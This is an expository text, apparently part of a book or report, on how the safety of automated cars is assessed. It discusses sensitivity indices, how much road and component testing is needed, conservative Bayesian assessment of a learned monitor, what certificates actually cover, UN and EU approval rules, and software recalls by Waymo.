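Shapley effects, which come from game theory, divide the output variance among the inputs in shares that sum to 1, even when the inputs are correlated. Engineers add the inputs one at a time, credit each with the additional variance it explains, and average that credit over every possible order. In the example, each input explains 0.62 of the variance if added first and 0.38 if added second, so each gets 0.5. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) applies the method to failure probabilities with correlated inputs, and *High-dimensional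 reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) extends it to models with many inputs.

Shapley effects can still mislead a designer. If the result depended only on the offset, the intrusion would get about 3% because it helps to predict the offset, even though changing the intrusion would not change the result. Engineers cannot use any index to separate influence from association unless they know what causes what, and for this they need the arrows in a network such as BMW's.

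This objection probably doesn't undermine the finding that speed dominates the risk in the blocked-lane scenario. In the fleet data for cars, speed's correlation with each of the other measured factors is no stronger than 0.17 in either direction, so speed is unlikely to look dangerous merely because it varies with something else.

### Rankings that depend on the traffic

Sobol indices describe a model together with the assumed distribution of its inputs. In the example with y, high speed was as common as low speed. The indices change considerably if it isn't:

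| Share of encounters at high speed | Offset | Angle | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

These are first-order indices. The formula is the same in every row, but the angle of the stopped car is the most important of the three factors in mostly fast traffic and the least important in mostly slow traffic. A ranking for a traffic-jam system therefore doesn't carry over to a motorway system, even with identical sensors. BMW's remedy also changes the distribution of speeds, because it makes the car drive more slowly in these encounters. The engineers have to repeat the analysis after such a change.

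The distribution of the inputs is often not well known. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, developed a way to check how much this matters without running more simulations. They divide the range of the inputs into boxes and change the weight of the cases in each box. A formula gives the combination of small changes that shifts an index the most, and they recalculate the indices with those weights. If the ranking of the inputs stays the same, it doesn't depend much on the assumed distribution.

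The check needs no new runs because an engineer can reweight the 16 combinations in the factorial design. Giving the eight high-speed combinations a joint weight of 10% instead of 50% produces the first row of the table. The check cannot test conditions that the simulation never included, because there are no cases to reweight. Engineers' prior beliefs about a failure probability can also affect the estimated risk when test data are scarce.

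### Factors outside the model

An input that the engineers hold constant has no variance, so its Sobol index is zero. BMW's blocked-lane model assumes the car always brakes at 7 m/s². The finding that braking accuracy hardly matters applies to small errors in controlling this deceleration, not to slippery roads, where the car may fail to stop in time even if all three sensors work perfectly.

Leaving out factors can also change which scenarios a car passes. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares simulations of detailed traffic scenarios with versions reduced to a few parameters. In one simplification, another vehicle changed lanes instantly, so the automated car had less time to react and many scenarios became critical. Descriptions with only three or five parameters were insufficient in some cases. A sensitivity analysis of the simplified scenarios could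 not have revealed this, because lane-change duration was no longer an input.

Engineers can include a doubtful factor even without good data on it. Popov and colleagues could not measure how often a car has an accident after detecting a hazard correctly, so they tried a range of values. Such a test shows whether the factor affects the accident probability and, if so, above what value the risk becomes unacceptable. For the blocked lane, the engineers could vary the deceleration in the same way to find how slippery the road can get before the car has to drive more slowly or hand over to the driver.

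## How much test evidence a learned component needs

The injury rate in the blocked-lane model, and every ranking that engineers derive from it, depends on how often the learned trackers fail. BMW's engineers estimated that failure rate from 1,000 staged encounters. A manufacturer could instead skip component testing, put finished cars on the road and count the crashes.

### Proving safety by driving

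Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the best-known case against relying on road tests. They worked at RAND, a US research organisation, and calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. If a fleet has exactly that death rate, its chance of driving n miles without a death is

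(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)ⁿ

A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. Driving that far without a death is therefore enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The fleet needs far more miles if some people die during the test. If its true death rate is 20% below the human rate, it has to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement with 95% confidence. That would take the hundred cars about 500 years. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so demonstrating a 20% improvement in reported injuries takes only 161 million miles. They concluded that developers cannot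 establish safety by test-driving before they sell the cars. Werling and colleagues call the attempt to do so the "Approval Trap".

At that time Google had the best-known fleet, with 55 cars and about 1.3 million miles of automated driving. The project later became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

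| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For serious injuries and deaths, the figures are 3 and 58. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The human figure for injury crashes is adjusted for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. Because the comparison doesn't separate sober, attentive drivers from others, it shows that Waymo's cars improve on present traffic but doesn't show whether they are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

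These are the company's own calculations, but outside researchers have reached a similar result with less data. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared crash reports for highly automated cars with police data on human drivers. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report. The researchers had to discard many duplicate and irrelevant reports, and they depended on Waymo for the mileage, which other companies don't publish. IIHS considers the federal reporting system too poor to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

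A fleet has since produced the evidence on injuries that seemed out of reach in 2016. The difference from human drivers turned out to be much larger than 20%, and a larger difference takes fewer miles to detect. Most of the miles came from a commercial service, so passengers and other road users were exposed to the cars while the evidence accumulated. The original objection therefore still applies to anyone who wants proof before release.

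Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles in the areas where it operates for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. Its total is close to the threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold assumes no deaths over that distance and a benchmark that covers all American roads.

### What a fleet's record leaves open

Most of Waymo's analysis pools all the software and hardware versions that the cars have used. This is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety, but it provides little evidence about the newest version. Suppose a new version drives 12 million miles before another replaces it. At the pooled rates, it would be in about eight injury crashes and would have a 12% chance of a serious one. If an error in the new version made serious crashes ten times as frequent, it would still have about a one-in-four chance of driving that distance without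 one.

To approve a new version, Waymo tests it against separate acceptance criteria and argues in a safety case that the remaining risk is reasonable. It uses the crash record to check whether this process has worked so far, not to approve new versions.

A crash record also provides little evidence about any single component. If one of BMW's three trackers got worse, the voter would mask most of its additional misses, and the crash rate might not change for a long time. If crashes did increase, the cause could be perception, planning, the brakes or the traffic. Manufacturers cannot rely on each other's crash records either. Waymo's cars use different sensors and software and drive on city streets, so their success is no evidence about how often a BMW tracker misses a stopped car on a German motorway.

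Engineers therefore need evidence about the component itself. They can collect it much faster than crash data because a component makes many decisions every mile.

### A monitor for an ASIL D safety goal

Kizito Salako and Rabiu Muhammad, of City St George's, University of London, work through such a case in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Their component is a learned monitor that contributes to an ASIL D safety goal. It is the checker in a doer/checker/fallback design. It either allows each plan the driving software proposes or intervenes. It can fail by allowing a dangerous plan (a miss) or by stopping a safe one (a false alarm).

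An assessor has to combine test results with prior beliefs about how likely a component is to fail. The simple estimate for BMW's channels initially treated every failure probability as equally likely. That poorly reflects what people believe about a component after months of development, and the starting belief strongly affects the estimate when failure probabilities are very small. But an assessor can rarely justify a complete probability distribution to use instead. The evidence may support 90% confidence that the monitor meets its target without showing how that 90% is spread over the values below the target, or the other 10% over the values above it.

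Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, then calculates which prior distribution consistent with those beliefs leaves the least confidence after the test.

In the example, the assessor is 90% sure before the test that the monitor fails in at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its decisions, or about one in nine billion. Because no classifier is perfect, the assessor also assumes that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. The assessor aims to be 95% sure that the failure probability is below a limit b, slightly looser than the target.

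The least favourable prior has only two possible values. It puts the 90% exactly on the target, the worst a monitor can be while still meeting it, and the remaining 10% just above the limit b, because a monitor that barely violates the limit has the best chance of passing the test. The assessor therefore has to distinguish a monitor exactly on the target from one just above b.

Before the test, the odds in favour of the good monitor are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each correct decision is very slightly more probable from the good monitor than from the bad one, and n correct decisions in a row multiply the odds by about

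e^(n × (b − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰))

Setting this equal to 19/9 and solving for n gives

n ≈ 0.747 / (b − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰)

For b = 10⁻⁹, the monitor needs about 840 million decisions without a failure, and for b = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ it needs 8.2 billion. The number grows without limit as b approaches the target, because the two candidates become indistinguishable. The guaranteed confidence that the monitor meets the target itself stays at 90% however long the test runs.

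### How much the starting belief is worth

The 0.747 depends entirely on the 90%. With b fixed at 10⁻⁹, other starting beliefs give very different amounts of testing:

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 840 million |
| 94% | 220 million |
| 95% | none |

The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths needs no starting belief and gives 3 billion. Compared with that figure, an assessor who starts out 90% sure needs less than a third of the testing, and one who starts out 95% sure needs none. The last row is logically correct, since the assessor already has the required confidence, but it shows how much of the final claim can come from judgement.

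Salako and Muhammad suggest obtaining the figure through formal interviews with experts, a method used in nuclear risk assessments. The experts would consider earlier test results, the quality of the development process and experience with similar systems. If several values are defensible, the assessor should repeat the calculation for each and see whether the conclusion changes, as it does in this example.

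An ASIL could enter the calculation through the starting belief. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) describe how careful development of conventional software gives assessors confidence that faults are rare, from which they infer that failures will be rare too. A small program may even contain no faults. If an assessor is 99% sure of that, and a faulty version would fail once in 1,000 uses, the overall failure probability is 1% of 1/1,000, or one in 100,000. The assessor gets this figure without having to observe 100,000 uses.

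That shortcut isn't available for a learned detector, because nobody expects one that never errs. Its developers have to argue directly that its error rate is below the target, and there is little experience to support a target like one in nine billion. The best of BMW's example channels missed no car in 1,000 encounters, which is compatible with a miss rate of up to 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. SMIRK's pedestrian detector missed about 2 in 1,000 nearby pedestrians even in simulated clear daylight. A monitor does a different task and may err less often, but 90% confidence that it meets the target before any operational test would need an extraordinary justification.

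### What counts as a decision

The figure of 840 million is less daunting given how often a monitor decides. In Salako and Muhammad's illustrative log, which is invented, successive entries are about a tenth of a second apart. At ten decisions a second, 840 million decisions take about 23,000 hours, which a hundred cars could cover in ten days of continuous driving.

This calculation is too optimistic. It treats every decision as an independent trial, but two decisions a tenth of a second apart concern almost the same situation. If only one decision a minute provided new evidence, the test would take 14 million hours. The result also applies to only one "operational slice", such as driving through junctions with traffic lights at 10 to 15 m/s on a dry day with a particular version of the software. It would not cover driving in a different speed band.

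Engineers must also establish the right answer for every decision the monitor makes. If the monitor allowed a plan, they can use later recordings to check whether the plan was safe. If it intervened, the recordings show only what happened after the car braked. A safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so the engineers must simulate what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that such simulations may not be definitive, and they leave labelling errors out of their model. With a limit of one failure in a billion, even one overlooked failure would overturn the conclusion.

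The reliability targets are only illustrative. Salako and Muhammad state that they did not derive them from ASIL D or relate them to the whole vehicle's hazard rate. The number 1.09 probably comes from the US death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, since the target is exactly one hundredth of that rate, although the target is per decision rather than per mile. At ten decisions a second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per decision permits 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or about one every 28,000 hours. This is 3,600 times the limit for random failures of ASIL D hardware. Some of those failures would be false alarms, and several in a row might belong to one event, but correcting for this is unlikely to close the gap. Passing the test would therefore not show that the monitor is good enough for an ASIL D goal.

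### After a single failure

If the monitor makes one mistake after completing its 840 million decisions, it needs roughly another 13 billion correct decisions, under the same assumptions, before the assessor is 95% sure again. That figure applies if the log records only that a failure occurred. If the log also records whether the failure was a miss or a false alarm, the figure rises to between 15 and 16 billion. Both figures are far larger than the original 840 million because the least favourable prior now puts a good monitor's failure probability at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type, so a single failure counts heavily against the monitor being good.

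A more detailed log makes the assessor's task harder, which seems odd. The difference is modest in this example but much larger for limits close to the target. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that has made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. Restoring the lost confidence appears to take about 9 billion further successes if the log doesn't record the type of failure, and about 10 trillion, roughly 1,000 times as many, if it does.

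This happens because the limit b is now only slightly above the target, so the good and the bad monitor fail almost equally often. A failure of unknown type therefore hardly changes the odds between them. But if the log shows that the failure was a miss, the odds can change a lot. The good monitor's failures might nearly all be false alarms, with misses at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵, while the bad monitor's might nearly all be misses. The recorded miss is then about 100,000 times more probable from the bad monitor, and it takes a very long run of successes to outweigh that.

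The gap is infinite if the assessor can defend a floor only for the two types of failure combined. A good monitor might then be incapable of missing anything and produce only false alarms. Under the least favourable prior, every good monitor is of this kind, so one recorded miss rules them all out. The guaranteed confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. An assessor who saw only "one failure" in the log, without its type, would still calculate a finite amount of further testing.

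The method is "conservative" in that it gives the most cautious answer for the data and model the assessor puts in. If the data leave out something important, a more complete analysis may be more cautious. Salako and Muhammad mention a similar finding by Peter Popov, who compared two ways of assessing automated cars. The conservative method ignored the different conditions in which the cars drove, and its results were sometimes more optimistic than those of an ordinary Bayesian analysis that included them.

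If the failure types are no longer known, an assessor can calculate the confidence for each possible combination and safely claim the lowest. Two unlabelled failures, for example, could be two misses, two false alarms or one of each, which gives three confidences to compare. The lowest will be zero unless the assessor also has separate evidence about how rare each type can realistically be. Recording each failure's type during testing takes less work.

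### When more successes reduce confidence

All these calculations assume that each decision is an independent trial with the same failure probability. To test how much this matters, Salako and Muhammad let the outcome of each decision depend on the one before. For this comparison they used far easier requirements, a target of one failure in 10,000 decisions and a limit of one in 100. The assessor also states how confident they are that the decisions are independent.

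If the assessor is completely sure of independence, confidence in the monitor rises with every success. If the assessor has any doubt, confidence rises at first, then falls and eventually approaches zero, even though the monitor has never failed. The decline starts later if the assessor is nearly sure of independence and had high confidence in the monitor to begin with.

A monitor that works only in clear weather illustrates why this happens. Suppose it fails in 2% of all decisions, twice the limit, but only in fog. During a long spell of clear weather, it can make 100,000 decisions without a failure. A monitor that just meets the target, with independent failures averaging one in 10,000 decisions, has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of doing the same. As a failure-free record gets longer, it therefore fits a monitor that fails in fog but has not yet met any increasingly better than one that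 just meets the target.

A perfect record is no surprise if the monitor is much better than its target, and an assessor would be right to raise this possibility. Under conservative inference, though, the assessor cannot give credit for it without evidence. More clear-weather driving would not settle the question. The engineers would have to test the monitor in fog, or show that the record already covers the relevant conditions in their real proportions.

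### Whether software has a failure probability

Some safety engineers reject the whole approach because software doesn't wear out, and a program given the same inputs and internal state does the same thing every time. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), Daniels and Tudor call it fundamentally flawed to model software as a series of trials with a constant chance of failure. Tudor had been blunter on a mailing list in *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020), calling it "nonsense" to accept that software has a reliability and to treat it as failing the way hardware does.

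Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run, so it works 65,535 times and is then certain to fail. Another program can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then crash on 29 February 2020. They also doubt that a million copies running for an hour each provide the same evidence as one copy running for a million hours. Even where the model fits, they add, a reliability claim holds only for the tested version, on the same hardware and in the same conditions of use.

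The usual defence of applying probability to software failures is that the program's inputs are random. One contributor to *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) concedes that nobody would need probability if they knew everything. But most programs have so many possible inputs that engineers can treat encountering one that causes a failure as a random event. This fits a pedestrian detector well, because its weights are fixed but nobody knows which combination of coat, light and background it will encounter next.

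Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the examples violate the model's conditions. An engineer first has to define a trial, with a known starting state, a triggering input and an outcome that is either success or failure. The outcome must not depend on earlier trials. A counter that keeps its value from one run to the next violates this condition, and resetting the memory before each trial restores independence. The leap-year program fails on a kind of input that the test never included, so the test gave no grounds for confidence about such inputs.

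Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agree with them that nobody can demonstrate extremely low failure rates, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour, before a system enters service, but see no reason to give up statistics when the target is less demanding. The software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 demands because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. Engineers eventually used statistical testing to show with high confidence that the software-based system met this target.

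Daniels and Tudor would rely on strict development standards and on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. They point out that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini answer that thirty years of good experience is itself a statistical argument, though a vague one. Making it precise would require showing how often systems developed to the standard achieved the required failure rate.

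The critics' alternative is weaker for learned components than for aircraft software. A formal proof needs a specification, and nobody has a complete one for recognising a pedestrian. The aviation record concerns programs that people wrote to explicit requirements, and even there Daniels and Tudor themselves regard faulty requirements as the main weakness. Developers of a pedestrian detector therefore have little choice but to measure how often it fails.

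Their warnings about misuse are still relevant to cars. Tracking software keeps a memory of earlier images, so a single image is a poor choice of trial. A fleet's driving record from March to November provides as little evidence about snow as the calendar program's record did about 29 February. Jones (2022, *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*) objected to both camps on a mailing list that nobody has the real-world data to decide which statistical technique suits software. That objection is too sweeping for simple protection systems, where the conditions for a valid trial are easy to check, but it is fair for software that drives through changing traffic.

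### Targets within reach of a test

BMW's staged encounters meet Ladkin's conditions better than a continuous log does. Each run has a defined beginning, a stopped car as the trigger and a clear result, and the engineers draw the conditions at random from fleet data. The number of runs required is also manageable, because the redundant design allows each channel to miss about 4 cars in 10,000. About 7,300 runs without a miss would show with 95% confidence that a channel stays within that limit.

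The 1,000 runs in the example are not enough for such a claim. The estimates of 1, 2 and 3 misses in 1,000 are averages over the possible values. An assessor who wants 95% confidence for each channel has to allow for about 3, 5 and 6 misses in 1,000, which raises the voter's calculated failure probability from 11 to about 63 in a million. This calculation still assumes that the channels fail independently.

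A retrained tracker is a new version, so its developers have to test it again. They can reuse the recorded encounters, but if they keep adjusting the tracker until it passes them, they are in effect training it on the test and need new recordings for the final assessment.

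## What certificates and approvals cover

Carmakers rarely repeat a supplier's tests, and no regulator can stage thousands of encounters with stopped cars for every new tracker. Both rely on documents that other people have issued. Companies announce at least four kinds of document as a "certification", although each rests on different evidence:

| Document | Who issues it | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
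| Process certificate | A private inspection company | How a supplier organises and documents its work |
| Part certificate | A private inspection company | The design, analyses and tests of one version of a chip or program |
| Assessment of a safety case | An assessor independent of the developers | The argument that a system is safe enough for its use, and the evidence behind it |
| Approval or permit | A public authority | Whatever the law prescribes, usually documents, audits and tests |

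ISO publishes standards but doesn't issue certificates. Inspection companies such as DEKRA and the various TÜV companies sell certification, normally to the company being inspected. ISO 26262 doesn't require an outside certificate. For ASIL D, it requires an assessor who doesn't depend on the developers' managers or budget, but the assessor may work for the same company.

### Audits of a development process

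An ASIL D process certificate covers a company's development process, though readers can easily mistake it for a grade of the product. AutoSys, a Taiwanese company that makes camera-based perception software for driver assistance and automated driving, obtained an ISO 26262 certificate at ASIL D in June 2026. According to DEKRA (2026), which carried out the audit, the certificate covers the company's process from safety management and system development to hardware and software design and production support. DEKRA found that AutoSys is able to support development at ASIL D. The announcement names no product and gives no detection rate.

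AutoSys's general manager expects the certified process to reduce design errors and shorten customers' own checks. That is plausible for conventional code. But nobody has established how the rigour of the process affects a neural network's miss rate, so the same process could produce a detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 or one in 10,000.

A certificate that Mobileye received on 22 October 2026 is more relevant to learned perception. The inspection company TÜV SÜD audited how Mobileye develops automatic emergency braking and found that the process complies with ISO 21448, the standard for performance insufficiencies. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that the audit covered the measures for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, including risks from the limits of sensors and perception. Mobileye's chief safety officer,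 Almog Shany, said the audit examined repeatable processes, systematic risk assessment and clearly assigned responsibilities.

An auditor can therefore confirm that Mobileye looks for missed pedestrians systematically, but a customer would need Mobileye's test results to know how many the braking system still misses. ISO 21448 has no integrity levels, so the certificate does not include an ASIL.

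### Certified parts

Synopsys, which licenses chip designs to manufacturers, announced the first product certificate under the AI specification ISO/PAS 8800 on 5 March 2026. The product is a block of circuitry, not a neural network. It implements MACsec, a technique that protects data on the car's internal Ethernet network from tampering (Suriyanarayanan, 2026, *World First*). SGS TÜV Saar evaluated it, and customers receive the assessment report, a safety analysis, a safety manual and a written safety argument.

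Suriyanarayanan argues that an automated car can brake too late if its sensor data arrive late or altered, and that ISO/PAS 8800 covers verified product behaviour as well as the development process. Both points are fair, but the certification covers only how the block transports data. If a tracker omits a stopped car from its list of objects, the block still delivers the incomplete list intact and on time.

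Synopsys lists the same block as certified to ASIL B, but compliant with ASIL D for systematic faults, which are design errors rather than random failures. A customer who needs ASIL D for both kinds of fault would have to add protection against random failures, for example by monitoring the block from outside.

Conventional software can get a similar assessment. *Elektrobit and Mobileye Collaborate on Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* (Shiraguppi, 2026) reports that the supplier Elektrobit's version of the Linux operating system has a positive technical assessment from TÜV Nord for ASIL B. Mobileye is integrating it into Mobileye Drive, its level 4 system. Engineers can specify how an operating system should allocate memory and schedule programs, but a neural network running on it may still fail to recognise a pedestrian.

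As of early December 2026, no certificate for a trained perception network at ASIL C or D appears to be public. This is not surprising, since an assessor would have no complete specification to check the network against and no table of methods showing what ASIL D requires of training. An inspection company could, however, certify the program that executes a network, the chip it runs on or a conventional checker beside it. An advertisement for any of these could truthfully mention both ASIL D and "AI perception", even if the network itself was not certified.

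Irene Chuang, a manager at the inspection company TÜV Rheinland Taiwan, told an industry forum that traditional testing rules are no longer enough now that AI is moving into steering and braking (Shu, 2026, *Rethinking road safety*).

A supplier who develops a part before knowing which car it will go into has to make assumptions about that car, and even a sound certificate for the part depends on them. An operating system supplier may assume, for instance, that a separate circuit restarts the computer if it hangs. If the carmaker leaves out that circuit, the certificate no longer supports the car's safety case. Carmakers therefore need the safety manual, which lists the assumptions, at least as much as the certificate.

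### Opinions on a safety case

In March 2026, TÜV SÜD issued a "formal recommendation" for the safety management system behind Mobileye's level 4 driving. S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* reports that the audit confirmed conformity with Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. The title of Mobileye's own page uses the word "certifies", but the text calls the result a recommendation and a step towards the standards for wider deployment.

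TÜV SÜD assessed how Mobileye manages safety, not whether a particular robotaxi is safe on particular roads. To judge a robotaxi's safety on those roads, an assessor has to follow a safety case from each hazard to the evidence and look for gaps. In BMW's blocked-lane example, the assessor might ask why the three channels should fail independently, whether the dummy targets reflect radar like real cars, and what happens on a road that is still wet after rain. The assessor then gives a reasoned opinion, often with conditions.

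Manufacturers seldom publish these reports or the safety cases because both reveal how the product works. The public therefore learns that an assessor was satisfied, but not which objections the assessor raised or how the manufacturer answered them.

### How BMW's level 3 system was approved

BMW needed a public authority's approval under UN Regulation 157 to sell the Personal Pilot L3. Countries adopted the regulation in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without supervision. A manufacturer applies to a national authority, which for BMW was Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. A technical service, often an inspection company, audits the documents and tests the car. If the authority grants approval, other countries that apply the regulation accept it.

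The regulation requires the car to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed up to the system's maximum, and the listed track tests include a target that is only partly in the lane. BMW's blocked lane is therefore a case that the authority has tested. Another requirement concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in front. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds

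(speed difference) / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If the automated car drives at 60 km/h and the other at 30 km/h, the limit is about 1.04 seconds, or a gap of 8.7 m.

Such tests expose a system that cannot handle the situation, but they are unlikely to catch one that fails rarely. A car that missed one partly blocked lane in 100 would still have about a 90% chance of passing ten runs in a row. In BMW's example, the system is allowed at most one failure in two million encounters. The authority therefore also has to rely on the audit of the manufacturer's analysis, which BMW carried out with its statistical model.

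The regulation lists ISO 26262 among the subjects in which auditors must be competent, but it does not set an ASIL for any function. BMW had to show that the system was free of unreasonable risk, and chose to do so with the positive risk balance and the sensitivity analysis.

Werling and colleagues point out that the regulation requires the manufacturer to monitor customers' cars after approval. They state that the Personal Pilot L3 has operated "within the expected norms", but they publish no figures, so outsiders cannot compare its record with the predicted injury rate.

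BMW later became the first carmaker to obtain approval for level 2 and level 3 systems in the same car, according to BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving*. The level 3 system did not work in construction zones, at toll plazas or below 3°C, and BMW charged €5,110 for it in Germany, according to BMWBLOG. The level 2 system in the new iX3 costs €1,450.

BMW, like Mercedes, has since dropped its level 3 option. Part of the option's cost came from lidar and powerful computers, and part from extensive validation and monitoring, according to *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege* in auto motor und sport. The manufacturer is responsible while a level 3 system drives, so it needs more evidence and documentation than for level 2. BMW's new level 2 system is approved under a different rule, UN Regulation 171 for driver assistance, so the company doesn't need separate national approvals in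 many European markets.

### What the rules of 2026 require

Regulation 157 covers only cars with somebody in the driving seat. On 24 June 2026, the same UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. This regulation, UN Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. Member countries have six months to object to a new regulation before it takes effect, so nobody could hold an approval under Regulation 185 by early December.

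The regulation requires a safety case and a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, which auditors inspect. Manufacturers must also show that their simulators, track tests and road tests are credible. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes the draft's safety standard, which is that the system must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This is stricter than BMW's positive risk balance if the human injury rates BMW uses for comparison include drunk and tired drivers.

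According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group explained in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. There could hardly be a formula for every situation in city traffic, as there is for vehicles cutting in. But a safety case leaves more to the assessor's judgement, and experienced engineers can rate the same hazard several ASILs apart. Since countries recognise each other's approvals, a lenient authority's mistake can affect roads it doesn't oversee.

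A companion document sets out similar requirements for countries outside the UN approval scheme, including the United States and China. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises them as an audited management system, a safety case, reporting after deployment, and virtual, track and road tests. The requirements are not binding in these countries until each one writes them into its own law.

Regulation 2022/1426, which already governs fully automated vehicles in the EU, also requires a management system, an assessment of the safety concept, tests and reports on vehicles in service. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative limit for market introduction, based on accidents with cars, lorries and buses in the EU. In a hypothetical example from BMW, human drivers cause 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour in motorway traffic jams. A traffic-jam system that just met the EU limit would cause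 ten times as many deaths per hour as those drivers, so one limit cannot suit every operational design domain.

The United States has no federal approval process for automated driving. Manufacturers declare that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, and in California the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits.

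China's industry ministry approves level 3 cars model by model. It approved the first two models in December 2025, for limited roads and speeds. China's version of ISO 26262, GB/T 34590, is recommended rather than mandatory.

None of these rules appears to require a particular ASIL for approval. Manufacturers use ASILs in their safety cases, where they usually cite compliance with ISO 26262 as evidence that hardware and software faults are rare enough. An authority would find it hard to accept an automated car without this evidence, but it should be just as reluctant to rely on this evidence alone.

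### When the software changes

Suppose BMW retrains its radar tracker on new images of stopped lorries. The supplier's process certificate stays valid because it covers how engineers make such changes. A certificate for the tracker itself would apply only to the old version. Engineers would have to analyse the change, repeat the affected tests and ask the inspection company to extend the certificate.

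When conventional software changes, engineers can often limit how much they retest. If a programmer corrects one line, the engineers can trace which functions use it. Retraining a neural network may change every weight, so no part of its old behaviour is certain to survive. A tracker retrained to detect lorries more reliably may have become worse at detecting motorcycles, and the engineers can find this out only by testing both again.

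Under the UN rules, the manufacturer must check whether an update affects anything on which the approval depends. If it does, the authority must extend the approval before the manufacturer sends the update to customers. This rule is sensible for a new braking function but hard to apply to a network, because improving it may have unintended side effects. The details for driverless vehicles are unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, "System updates and thresholds" was still on a list of open points for the guidance to Regulation 185 in May 2026, and a UN reference document on AI in vehicles is not due until June 2027.

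In the US, a company can update its cars before filing a recall. By 6 November 2026, Waymo had corrected how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic, and it filed the recall on 19 November. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and then had a collision after something temporarily hid the officer from view.

A fast software update helps only if it fixes the fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that all affected cars had received the new software. But The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations NHTSA is now examining took place after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. It is easy to verify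 that every car has received an update, and many recalls of mechanical parts end once the repair is made. For driving software, the company also has to show that the cars now behave differently.

### Waymo's closed lanes

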